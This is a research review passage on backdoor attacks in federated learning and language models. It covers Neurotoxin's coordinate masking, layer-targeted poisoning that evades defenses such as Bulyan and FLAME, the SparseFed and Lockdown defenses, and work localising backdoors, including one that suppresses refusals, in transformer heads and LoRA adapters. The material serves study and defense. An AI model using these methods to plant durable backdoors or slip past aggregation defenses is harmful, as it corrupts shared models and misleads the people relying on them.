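The best mask covered between 1% and 5% of the coordinates, depending on the trigger. Large masks mostly did worse than no mask, since they leave the attacker too few coordinates to implant the backdoor in the rounds available. In ResNet18, which has 11.17 million parameters, a 5% mask blocks about 560,000 coordinates and leaves more than 10.6 million open. A defender who looks for updates with only a few non-zero entries would therefore miss Neurotoxin. A better sign of the attack is zeros in the coordinates that honest clients change most.

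### How long the backdoors lasted

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on ten tasks. Two involved predicting the next word in Reddit posts, one with a small recurrent network and the other with the much larger GPT-2. Two more involved classifying the sentiment of tweets and of film reviews. The other six used images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST. Each task had between 1,000 and 8,000 clients, and normally ten took part in a round. One of the ten was malicious during the attack, which lasted at least 40 rounds because the unmasked attack needed that many to reach 100% success on all the triggers. The server always clipped norms, using the tightest bound that did not slow normal training.

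These are some of the lifespans they reported:

| Setting | Without mask | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Word prediction, two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| Word prediction, one-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| Word prediction, 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 |
| Word prediction, 40 attacked rounds | 17 | 70 |
| The same, with noise added by the server | 13 | 41 |
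| The same, attacker present every second round | 11 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, one class relabelled as another | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100, one class relabelled as another | 943 | 1,723 |

The backdoor with a one-word trigger was the hardest to maintain. Its trigger was a common adjective, after which the model would suggest the rest of an insulting sentence word by word. Honest users type such words all the time, so their training keeps adjusting the weights that handle them. Of the three trigger lengths, masking helped this one most, extending the backdoor's lifespan almost fourfold. Phrases about roads in particular cities are rarer in honest data, and the backdoor they triggered already lasted longer without masking.

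In the test with 100 clients per round, one client was malicious in each of 150 rounds, so 150 of the 300,000 updates were malicious, or one in 2,000.

Noise added by the server weakened Neurotoxin more than the unmasked attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that honest clients already keep disturbing the coordinates the unmasked backdoor uses, so extra noise makes less difference to it. Neurotoxin uses coordinates that are rarely disturbed until the server adds the same level of noise to every coordinate. Its backdoor still lasted about three times as long as the unmasked one. The noise was weak enough to leave main-task accuracy intact, and far below the amount needed to give clients formal privacy guarantees.

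Masking helped little where the backdoor was already easy to plant, as with GPT-2 and the film reviews. It also helped less after a longer attack. With 100 attacked rounds, the backdoor for phrases about roads lasted 173 rounds with the mask and 159 without. On one EMNIST task, the Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds, so its lifespan could not be measured. Main-task accuracy in word prediction fell by less than one percentage point during the attack. On CIFAR-10, with one class relabelled, main-task accuracy was 62.3% when the masked attack stopped, compared with 65.2% for the unmasked attack and 67.5% before either began. It later rose above its starting point.

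Later tests of Neurotoxin were less favourable. *DOPA* found a much lower success rate when the server selected the attacker fewer than ten times, rather than in 40 consecutive rounds. Lengthening the attack to 100 rounds brought the results against clipping and noise back in line with the original ones. This is consistent with the attack's design, since restricting it to rarely updated coordinates makes the backdoor slower to learn. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. Neurotoxin's success rate declined gradually, while that of a newer attack that also optimises its trigger held steady for over 1,000 rounds.

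*SPA* (2025) made a backdoor last through the representations the network learns, rather than through the choice of which weights to change. It trains the network to represent triggered inputs much like genuine members of the target class, so honest training on that class is less likely to undo the backdoor. With three malicious clients and an attack window of 100 rounds, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack ended.

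### The curvature explanation

Zhang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the backdoor was to changes in the weights. Let $L$ be the model's loss on the poisoned data, and let $\delta$ be the change that honest training makes after the attacker leaves. For small changes,

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta ,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes its curvature. Once the attacker has trained the backdoor well, the gradient $\nabla L$ is close to zero, and the last term decides how quickly the loss grows. If $\delta$ were random, with variance $v$ in each coordinate, the expected growth would be

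$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

half of $v$ times the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. A smaller trace means a flatter loss and a backdoor that tolerates more change. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ gives the curvature in the steepest direction.

| Task | Lifespan, no mask → Neurotoxin | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 116 → 405 | 2,331 → 668 | 899 → 210 |
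| Tweets | 278 → 416 | 0.097 → 0.027 | 0.004 → 0.002 |

Both measures fell when the attacker used a mask, and the backdoor lasted longer. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than in the previous table; this run used a 5% mask. The trace fell by a factor of about 3.5 in both tasks, but the lifespan grew by a factor of 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 on tweets.

The theory also has a gap. Honest updates concentrate in the heavy hitters, which is why the attack avoids those coordinates, but the trace gives every coordinate equal weight. It therefore doesn't measure whether the loss is flat in the directions that honest clients take. The formula also holds only for small changes, and hundreds of rounds of training may add up to a large one. The measurements fit the idea that Neurotoxin finds more stable backdoors, but they don't establish why.

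### Lasting longer is not the same as hiding

Neurotoxin was designed to keep a backdoor in the model after the attacker stops sending updates. In their first tests, Zhang and colleagues tried only one detector, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal updates and flags those it reconstructs badly. It did not stop the backdoor on MNIST. They did not test Krum, Bulyan, the median or the trimmed mean, because earlier attacks had already defeated these rules and running them takes a lot of computation. They also argued that servers using secure aggregation can't inspect individual updates.

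The mask may even make the attacker easier to spot. Suppose the masked coordinates hold a share $r$ of the squared length of the global update $G$. A malicious update $\Delta_m$ that is zero in all of them can only overlap with the rest of $G$, so

$$\cos(\Delta_m, G) \le \sqrt{1-r} .$$

In the ten-coordinate example, $r$ is 0.99, so the cosine is at most about 0.1 and the two vectors are at least 84 degrees apart. If half the squared length is in the masked coordinates, the cosine is at most 0.71 and the angle is at least 45 degrees. A server that compares each client with a trusted direction, as FLTrust does, would give the attacker a low weight when the cosine is small. How well this works depends on the honest clients, whose individual updates are noisy and may also point well away from their average.

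Published descriptions of Neurotoxin's stealth differ. *FedSurrogate* calls it stealthier than attacks on all parameters. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls it vulnerable to robust detection because nothing keeps its updates close to honest ones. The calculation above supports Yang and colleagues, but detection tests run in 2026 are better evidence than either description.

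### Redundant and unimportant weights

Rarely updated coordinates have a further drawback for an attacker when the server checks each coordinate separately. The amount an attacker can change a coordinate without failing the check is a multiple of the standard deviation of honest clients' updates there. Honest clients barely change these coordinates, so their updates differ little and a modest malicious change stands out.

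*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024), submitted in April 2022, develops an idea similar to Neurotoxin's. The attacker first behaves honestly for some rounds and records the largest change in each weight of the global model. It then looks for weights that have changed little and that also affect how the model responds to the trigger. The second condition excludes weights that change little only because they contribute almost nothing to the output, since a backdoor can't use those. The attacker selects weights within each layer, because typical values differ between layers, and freezes all the others while it trains the backdoor. The paper calls the selected items neurons, but each is a single entry in a weight matrix.

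This attack is much sparser than Neurotoxin. Using fewer than 20% of the weights, it succeeded more than 88% of the time on all four tasks: detecting retinal disease, recognising faces, predicting loan status and spotting malicious comments. It also did less damage to the main task. In face recognition, where each person's photographs belonged to a single client, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points in the attacked round, compared with 46 for a backdoor spread over the whole model. A server would still find a 21-point drop hard to overlook.

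After a single attacked round, the backdoor in selected weights outlasted one in randomly chosen weights, but the backdoor spread over the whole model lasted longest. It had changed the model so drastically that honest clients needed longer to repair it. Restricting the coordinates therefore shortened the backdoor's lifespan in Shi and colleagues' study, although it had extended the lifespan in Zhang and colleagues' study. This may be because Shi and colleagues enlarged the update in their unrestricted attack, while Zhang and colleagues always clipped theirs.

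Krum stopped a single enlarged update from this attacker, but when the attacker sent smaller ones over many rounds, the backdoor reached 94% success. The coordinate-wise median held the repeated attack to a success rate of about a third, because the median update to a weight stays small when honest clients barely change that weight. Shi and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the changes to the selected weights small, and success against the median rose to 85%. The median limited how far the attacker could move each weight but still allowed enough change for a backdoor, much as Baruch and colleagues had found for small shifts in every coordinate.

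Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, chose weights by importance instead of movement. They gave weight $j$ the score

$$(w_t[j] - w_{t-1}[j])\; w_t[j] ,$$

and selected the 1% with the lowest scores in each layer. The score is negative when training is shrinking a weight towards zero, so the lowest scores belong to weights that honest clients are actively reducing. "Unimportant" here does not mean "rarely changed". The attacker flips the sign of some of these weights so that the network responds more strongly to the trigger, then trains the whole model on poisoned data while also adjusting the trigger pattern. The 1% is only a starting point, and the final update can differ anywhere.

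Against Bulyan, Fang and Chen had to drop the sign of the score and select weights where both the value and its recent change were small. Flipping a weight $w$ moves it by $2|w|$, so flipping small weights makes smaller changes, which are harder to detect. With two malicious clients out of 20 and non-IID data, the attack's success rate after 100 rounds was about 10% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image task. With four malicious clients, which is within the limit that Bulyan's proof allows, it rose to 61% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Tiny-ImageNet.

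They also beat Robust LR, which treats each client's update as a vote to raise or lower each parameter. Where too few clients agree, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction. The attack changed so few votes that the server reversed about as many coordinates as it would have without an attacker. In the same experiments, Neurotoxin failed on Tiny-ImageNet against Bulyan, Robust LR and a clustering defense.

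Fang and Chen's ablation suggests that the choice of weights often mattered little. They tested parts of the attack against a defense that clips the model and adds noise. On CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoned training reached 87% success after 50 rounds. Adding the sign flips raised this to 89%, and optimising the trigger raised it to 99%. The flips mattered more on Tiny-ImageNet, where the same three steps gave 51%, 71% and 99%.

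### SparseFed applies only the largest coordinates

A server can also turn the idea around and refuse to change the quiet coordinates. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, had proposed this before Neurotoxin appeared, and Panda was a lead author of both papers. Each round, the server clips the updates, averages them and adds the result to a running memory $e_t$. It then applies only the $k$ largest entries of the total and keeps the rest for later. Leaving out a momentum term, the rule is

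$$m_t = e_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{clip}(\Delta_i), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \operatorname{top}_k(m_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = m_t - \operatorname{top}_k(m_t).$$

Here $k$ is a number of coordinates, not a percentage. The memory, called error feedback, lets small but consistent changes from honest clients eventually reach the model, when the server would otherwise lose them.

Both steps are necessary. Without clipping, an attacker could enlarge its update until its own coordinates made up the top $k$, and the attack succeeded completely in a test of this setup. With clipping alone, small deviations pass in every round and build up.

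Panda and colleagues describe this build-up with a bound on how far a poisoned model can end up from a clean one. Let $\rho$ limit the attacker's contribution per round, let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the learning rates over training, and let $c$ limit how much any coordinate of the honest update can change when the model changes. For $d$ coordinates, the distance, measured as the sum of absolute differences, is at most

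$$\Lambda\,(1+dc)^{\Lambda}\,\rho \quad\text{without SparseFed, and}\quad \Lambda\,(1+2kc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho+2\gamma) \quad\text{with it,}$$

as long as $2k$ is smaller than $d$. The first factor grows more slowly because an error can spread through fewer coordinates in each round. The price is $\gamma$, which limits the difference between the full update and the part the server applies, and which tends to grow as $k$ shrinks. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be loose. A bound on distance also doesn't settle whether a backdoor works, since a small change to the right weights may be enough.

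In their main experiments, about 100 clients took part in each round, each with images from a single class. On average, two were malicious and sent identical updates. The attacker tried to make the model mislabel a chosen set of 500 images without adding a trigger to them. The experiments on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, used 35 clients per round, and the attacker tried to make the model label 7s as 1s. The table gives the attacker's success rate when the server clips the norms of updates.

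| Server's rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | did not converge |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | did not converge |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

How much accuracy SparseFed loses depends on $k$. Without an attack, a network of about 7 million parameters reached 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging and 88.0% with clipping. SparseFed reached 87.0% when it applied 50,000 coordinates per round, but only 79.8% with 1,000. For the first three datasets, Panda and colleagues give $k$ as 1,000 in the main text and 5,000 in the appendix. The strongest protection and the smallest loss of accuracy may therefore come from different settings.

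When Zhang and colleagues tested SparseFed against Neurotoxin on word prediction, the defense weakened the attack but didn't stop it, even though SparseFed seems well suited to stopping an attack that avoids the coordinates its server changes. The masked backdoor also still outlasted the unmasked one. They don't explain why. SparseFed's algorithm suggests some reasons, although neither paper tests them.

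Error feedback is the most likely explanation. The server stores changes to rarely updated coordinates and applies them later instead of discarding them. Suppose an entry must reach 0.40 to be among the top $k$, and the attacker adds 0.02 to the same coordinate in every round. After 20 rounds, the stored change reaches 0.40 and the server applies it all at once. Honest contributions to that coordinate may largely cancel out over the same period. An attack of 40 or more rounds is long enough for this buildup.

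The memory can also help the attacker. After applying a coordinate, the server resets its entry to zero, so that coordinate may have to build up again before it is next applied. Neurotoxin masks the coordinates that moved most in the last round, which under SparseFed include many that the server has just reset. The coordinates it leaves free may therefore be closer to being applied than the ones it avoids.

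SparseFed's update rule makes it harder to plant a backdoor in coordinates that honest clients rarely change, but it could also protect a backdoor that is already there. The server changes only a few coordinates per round, mostly those with large honest updates. The rarely changed coordinates therefore stay the same for longer, which may make the backdoor harder for later training to remove.

### Lockdown confines each client to a subspace

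SparseFed chooses coordinates after the clients have trained, while *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) restricts them during training. Huang and colleagues had first tried to remove a federated backdoor from a finished model by pruning suspicious parts of the network, but the pruning needed to cut the backdoor's success rate to about 30% also reduced accuracy by about 35%. After many rounds of averaging, the poisoned weights looked too much like the others to be singled out. *Lockdown* calls this "poison-coupling" and tries to prevent it by giving each client access to only a quarter of the parameters.

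Each client has a *mask*, a list of the coordinates it may train. All clients start with the same random mask, and training then proceeds as follows:

1. The server sends each client the current values of the coordinates in its mask.
2. From the second round on, the client adds some coordinates from outside the mask, choosing those with the largest gradients on its own data.
3. It trains only the coordinates in the mask, then drops as many as it added, choosing those with the smallest weights.
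4. It returns its new values and mask, and the server averages the changes.

After the last round, the server keeps each coordinate that appears in at least half of the clients' masks and sets the rest to zero. This should remove weights that only the backdoor uses, because honest clients have no use for them and will leave them out of their masks. With four attackers among 40 clients, a coordinate must be in at least 16 honest clients' masks to be kept.

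Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 over 200 rounds, with half of each attacker's data poisoned:

| | IID: backdoor success rate | IID: main-task accuracy | Non-IID: backdoor success rate | Non-IID: main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.1% | 91.0% | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 61.7% | 90.9% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| Krum | 4.3% | 76.4% | 11.1% | 43.4% |
| Lockdown | 7.1% | 90.1% | 3.4% | 86.1% |

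Krum also stopped most of the backdoor, but it greatly reduced accuracy, especially on non-IID data. Lockdown reduced accuracy by one to three percentage points and cut the data sent between server and clients by three quarters. It worked better when the attackers poisoned more of their data, because their masks then moved further from the honest ones. On non-IID data, the backdoor's success rate was 7.6% when 5% of their data was poisoned and 3.3% when 80% was. Huang and colleagues added norm clipping to defend against enlarged updates.

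Neurotoxin reached only 2.6% success against Lockdown on IID data and 1.8% on non-IID data, but two features of the test weaken this result. The attackers used a 25% mask, which in Zhang and colleagues' word-prediction tests gave one trigger about the same lifespan as no mask and drastically shortened the other two. The attackers also remained until the end of training, so the test did not measure durability, which Neurotoxin was built to provide. There is still good reason to expect Lockdown to resist the attack. If a backdoor relies on coordinates that honest clients don't use, those clients will tend to leave them out of their masks, and the final vote will remove them.

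An attacker who knows the procedure can target coordinates that will win the vote. Huang and colleagues tested attackers who kept the shared starting mask and never updated it. In the default settings, each honest client replaced at most 0.01% of a layer's coordinates per round, so honest clients' masks stayed close to the starting one and these clients kept voting for the attackers' coordinates. The backdoor succeeded 63.5% of the time on IID data and 86.3% on non-IID data. Raising the initial replacement rate to 10% reduced these success rates to 3.5% and 4.6% and lowered accuracy by a little over one point.

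Huang and colleagues had no such remedy for an attacker who knows which coordinates will survive the final vote and trains the backdoor only in those. This attack had a 44.7% success rate on IID data. Their table gives 86.3% for non-IID data, but the whole row repeats the figures for the fixed-mask attack, so it may be a copying error. They consider the attack difficult to carry out in a real system because the attacker would need the final mask or other clients' masks.

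## Finding the layers that carry a backdoor (2023 and 2024)

Neurotoxin and related attacks choose single coordinates, but Zhuang and colleagues looked for whole layers in a paper posted in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They report that a backdoor usually depends on a small set of layers, which they call *backdoor-critical*. Removing these layers from a poisoned model disables the backdoor, and copying them into a clean model installs it.

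Their first example was a small convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image and combines the results in fully connected layers. They trained it on clean pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, trained a copy further on pictures with a trigger, and exchanged layers between the two. The backdoor still worked after they replaced any single layer with its clean version, except the weight matrix of the first fully connected layer. Copying that matrix alone into the clean network was enough to install the backdoor.

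Based on the layer sizes in the paper, this matrix holds about 98% of the CNN's parameters, so an attacker who changes only this layer still changes almost the whole update.

### Layer Substitution Analysis

Zhuang and colleagues turned these exchanges into a procedure, *Layer Substitution Analysis*, that a malicious client can run on its own data. The client sets aside some images to measure the backdoor success rate.

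1. The client trains the global model on clean data until it converges. It then trains a copy of the result on poisoned data.
2. It puts one clean layer at a time into the poisoned model and measures how far the success rate falls. It ranks the layers by this drop.
3. It copies poisoned layers into the clean model in that order, adding one at a time, until the success rate reaches a set share $\tau$ of the poisoned model's rate. The copied layers are the critical ones.

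If $B(w)$ is the success rate of model $w$, the drop for layer $l$ in step 2 is

$$\text{drop}(l) = B(w_{\text{poisoned}}) - B(w_{\text{poisoned, with layer } l \text{ from the clean model}}).$$

Zhuang and colleagues normally set $\tau$ to 0.95. In the following invented example, the backdoor succeeds 96% of the time in a poisoned five-layer network, so step 3 ends when the success rate reaches $0.95 \times 96\% = 91.2\%$.

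| Layer replaced | Success rate afterwards | Drop, in points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 93% | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 71% | 25 | 3 |
| 4 | 34% | 62 | 1 |
| 5 | 58% | 38 | 2 |

The client now copies layers into the clean model:

| Poisoned layers in the clean model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% |
| 4 and 5 | 78% |
| 4, 5 and 3 | 93% |

The critical layers are 3, 4 and 5. With $\tau$ at 0.8, the client would have stopped at 76.8% and listed only layers 4 and 5, so the size of the set depends partly on the threshold. The five drops add up to 129 points, more than the 96 available, because the backdoor depends on several layers together and replacing any one of them can break it.

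Step 2 can also miss a layer that has a substitute. Suppose layers 1 and 2 each held a complete copy of the backdoor. Replacing either layer would leave the other copy working, so both drops would be close to zero and both layers would rank last, although either could install the backdoor alone. The procedure therefore finds a set of layers that is enough to carry the backdoor, but smaller or entirely different sets may also be enough.

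The swaps require testing but no further training, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. The client needs the trigger to measure how well the backdoor works. A server doesn't have the trigger, so defenses such as *FedSurrogate* have to estimate the critical layers from the updates.

### Where the critical layers lie

Zhuang and colleagues applied the analysis to several networks and triggers. They count every weight matrix and bias vector as a separate layer, so ResNet18 has 62 layers. But their percentages for ResNet18 fit a total of 41, which excludes the 21 bias vectors, none of which was ever critical.

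| Network | Trigger | Critical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Pixel pattern | The first fully connected weight matrix |
| ResNet18 | Pixel pattern | About 9%, including the last layer |
| ResNet18 | Dynamic pattern, which a second network generates | 17 layers, or 41% |
| ResNet18 | Photo filter applied to the whole image | 3 convolutional layers, or 7%, without the last layer |
| LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts words | Text | Only the encoder, at the input |
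| BERT and DistilBERT, which classify sentences | Text | Attention and linear layers, with the attention layers near the output, but not the final classifier |

In the CNN, moving the pixel pattern to another part of the image did not change which layers carried the backdoor. In ResNet18, square, apple and watermark triggers gave partly different sets of layers, but all three sets included the last layer.

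Zhuang and colleagues suggest that deeper layers are more often critical because early layers detect edges and textures, while later ones combine these into objects. The table only partly supports this, since the photo-filter backdoor in ResNet18 doesn't depend on the last layer, and the critical layer in the LSTM is the first one. A server that checked only the final classifier would miss the backdoor in both cases and in BERT.

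The percentage of layers is also a poor measure of the percentage of coordinates. ResNet18's largest convolutional layers each have 2.36 million weights, or 21% of the network. If one of them is critical, a set of only three or four layers that includes it covers a large part of the update.

Later work on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, also found that the layers involved depend on the trigger. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) compared a network's internal values for the same images with and without a trigger. At each layer, they averaged the differences into a single direction and added it to the values for clean images to see whether the backdoor fired. When they added it only to the part of the network that collects information for the final prediction, the backdoor's success rate usually rose sharply over two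 or three layers. These layers varied between attacks, but for a given attack the pattern was similar across three datasets and different poisoning rates. For one attack, the rise began at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets.

They also removed the chosen direction from every weight matrix that adds to the network's running state. Averaged over 33 models, this cut the backdoor success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. One direction controlled these backdoors, but removing it meant editing matrices throughout the network, so a compact backdoor may not be confined to a few layers.

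### How stable the critical set is

If the same layers were critical in every round, an attacker could run the analysis once, and a defender would know which layers to watch. Zhuang and colleagues found that ResNet18 had much the same critical layers when trained from different random weights. Training settings mattered more. Across three learning rates and four lengths of training, the number of critical layers ranged from 4 to 10 out of 62, with more at the lowest learning rate.

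The set of critical layers also changes during federated training. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with ResNet18 on IID data from CIFAR-10, under plain averaging. Success was higher when the attacker repeated the analysis more often, and it was only 37.9% when the attacker reused the first round's set throughout. However, in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on ResNet18 with FLAME as the defense and found that longer intervals between analyses made little difference to success. They conclude that the critical layers "generally remain consistent".

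The two results may be compatible. The first round's analysis uses a global model that has barely been trained, and repeating the analysis at intervals corrects the early mistakes even if the set of layers changes slowly afterwards. Foroughi and colleagues also found that copying poisoned layers into a clean model often harms both the main task and the backdoor, because each layer depends on particular inputs from the layers before it. Their attacker therefore trains the copied layers further while keeping the rest of the model fixed, which may make an outdated list of layers less harmful to the attack.

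In another test by Zhuang and colleagues, errors in the list of critical layers weakened the attack surprisingly little. The success rate stayed at about 80% when they randomly dropped 60% of the critical layers, or added non-critical layers equal to 90% of the number of critical ones. This seems to conflict with the 37.9% for an outdated list. The difference may be because random omissions change from round to round, so each critical layer is still poisoned some of the time, whereas an outdated list repeats the same errors. The result also suggests that the 95% threshold selects more layers than the backdoor needs.

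The best test of whether the choice of layers matters compares critical layers with an equal number of others. Zhuang and colleagues did this under FLAME, with IID data from CIFAR-10:

| Layers the attacker poisoned | Success rate, VGG19 | Success rate, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical layers | 83.9% | 89.9% |
| The same number of non-critical layers | 3.4% | 46.5% |

FLAME accepted at least 98.5% of the malicious updates in all four cases, so the differences in the backdoor's success come from the layers, not the filter. Outside the critical layers, the backdoor failed almost completely in VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, but still worked nearly half the time in ResNet18, so the distinction between critical and other layers is less sharp in ResNet18.

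### The conflict with research on memorisation

Learning a backdoor resembles memorising mislabelled examples, because the network learns to give certain images the wrong labels. In 2021, researchers argued that networks memorise such examples in their last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* and found that memorised examples don't depend on any particular small group of layers.

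They gave random wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), and trained networks until they had learned nearly all of the labels, including the wrong ones. During training, the mislabelled images contributed as much to the size of the gradient as all the correctly labelled images. But no layer was clearly influenced more by the mislabelled images than by the correctly labelled ones.

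They then replaced one layer at a time with a version of the same layer from earlier in training. Restoring the last layers to versions from before the network learned the wrong labels did little to make it forget them, which suggests that those layers had not memorised the labels. The layers that did matter differed between networks, and they were usually ones that the network also needed to classify the correctly labelled images.

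In a stricter test, they reset a layer to its starting values and retrained it using only correctly labelled images, with all other layers fixed. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retraining had not included those images, so the other layers must already have held the information.

Maini and colleagues did find localisation when they looked at units smaller than a layer. They switched off neurons (or, in convolutional layers, whole channels) until the network changed its answer for a given image. They had to switch off about 5 for a mislabelled image and 16 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over several layers. A survey, *SoK* (2023), reports evidence for both views and notes that the pattern also depends on a network's architecture and depth.

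Zhuang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the difference in tasks. A backdoor links one trigger to one label, whereas Maini and colleagues' networks had to learn many difficult examples, which requires more changes to the parameters. This is plausible, because thousands of triggered images follow a single rule, while randomly mislabelled images have no rule in common. The dynamic triggers, which vary from image to image, also fit the explanation, since they needed 17 layers compared with about four for a fixed pattern.

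The experiments also differ in how the networks were trained, which this explanation doesn't account for. Zhuang and colleagues' poisoned model starts as a copy of the finished clean model, so the two differ only by the last stretch of training, and a layer that hardly changed during it can't appear critical. Maini and colleagues' networks learned correct and wrong labels together from the start. Layer substitution also doesn't include a retraining test like theirs. If a critical layer were reset and retrained on clean data inside a poisoned model, the backdoor might come back, as the wrong labels did. That would mean the other layers also hold enough information to restore it.

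### Backdoors in language models

Researchers have since looked for backdoors in language models, mostly by switching off parts of a trained model. These models are stacks of transformer layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word position separately. None of the studies below used federated learning, so they describe backdoors that have not been averaged with honest updates.

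Studies disagree about which parts of a language model matter most to a backdoor. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified the MLPs as most important, while Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, traced backdoors to attention heads. In their best case, switching off about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate by over 90%. A LessWrong essay, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced these results on two models but objects to how they are scored. An attack counts as successful only if the model produces one exact sentence, so a model that answers a trigger with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" is scored as if the backdoor had been removed.

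Papers also disagree about whether a backdoor has its own components. *SafeSeek* (2026) found that 1.7% of the components of a LLaMA model and 6.8% of those of a Qwen model could reproduce a backdoor completely, and concluded that these components are separate from the models' normal abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch from English to another language after a trigger. It compared the ten heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for choosing the output language in ordinary text. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads. The results may differ partly because the behaviours differ, since a model that can already write French does not need new components to do so.

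Such a backdoor can also work in several stages. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) traces these stages in one of these models. Early attention heads combine the words of the trigger, the middle layers carry the signal, and the last MLP turns it into French. Disrupting any stage could disable the backdoor, but no single stage could install it. Many internal features responded almost perfectly to the trigger, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. A defender who finds where a model reacts to a trigger has therefore not necessarily found where to remove the backdoor. Layer substitution avoids this mistake because it measures the model's behaviour.

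The effect of removing parts of a model also depends on the behaviour that the backdoor triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested whether such removal destroys a backdoor before the model's general abilities, and found that it did for a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads cut the backdoor's success rate from 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLPs cut it to 7%, while the model kept about three quarters of its score on a test of general knowledge. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the output persisted and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model deteriorated.

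### Backdoors in adapters

Zhuang and colleagues left adapters to future work. Clients can train an adapter instead of a whole language model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product is added to it.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, looked for the backdoor in an adapter for a small Qwen model with 24 layers. They removed from the adapter the directions that respond most strongly to trigger-like phrases, in one group of layers or modules at a time. At first the MLPs seemed to carry everything, since editing them alone reduced success to zero. But that edit had changed the adapter about seven times as much as the edit to the attention modules. When every group received the same total change, the late layers came out ahead:

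| Part of the adapter edited | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Late layers (16–23) | 12.5% |
| All layers | 19.6% |
| MLPs only | 30.4% |
| Attention only | 46.2% |
| Middle layers (8–15) | 66.7% |
| Early layers (0–7) | 70.8% |

This matches the tendency Zhuang and colleagues saw in image networks and BERT. Editing the wrong layers raised the attack's success rate and increased the share of clean inputs that triggered the backdoor from 8.3% to as much as 66.7%. Fu and Gao suggest that damage to the early layers disrupts normal instruction-following, so the model gives the memorised response instead.

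Fu and Gao reduced the backdoor's success to zero by removing the strongest direction from every module, but one pass of training on five poisoned examples restored it to 100%. The same pass left a clean model at zero, so the edit had not removed every trace of the backdoor. In a different model, Spark-X2.6-4B, removing a single direction barely weakened the backdoor because the adapter had spread it over all eight available directions.

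The strongest evidence against localisation in ordinary adapters comes from Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They trained three language models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a tag appeared, and searched each adapter for the components responsible. Their standard was stricter than layer substitution's. The backdoor had to fail on every test prompt when the chosen components were removed, and work about as well as before when only those components were kept.

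In ordinary LoRA adapters, the sets that passed both tests were large, with medians between 41% and 97% of all components, depending on the model and which layers had adapters. In five of six configurations, removing a random set of the same size typically stopped the backdoor too, so the search had not isolated components specific to the backdoor. Removing the top-ranked 21% to 39% of components was enough to stop the backdoor, but reproducing it took more. The two criteria for a critical layer, disabling the backdoor and installing it, can therefore select sets of quite different sizes.

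Masiak and colleagues then trained adapters that use only a few components for each word. The sets shrank in all 30 matched comparisons, to as little as 3% of the adapter, so the training method partly determines how concentrated a backdoor is. Masiak and colleagues call the results of Yu and colleagues' search for attention heads inconsistent, because the effect did not appear with other types of backdoor.

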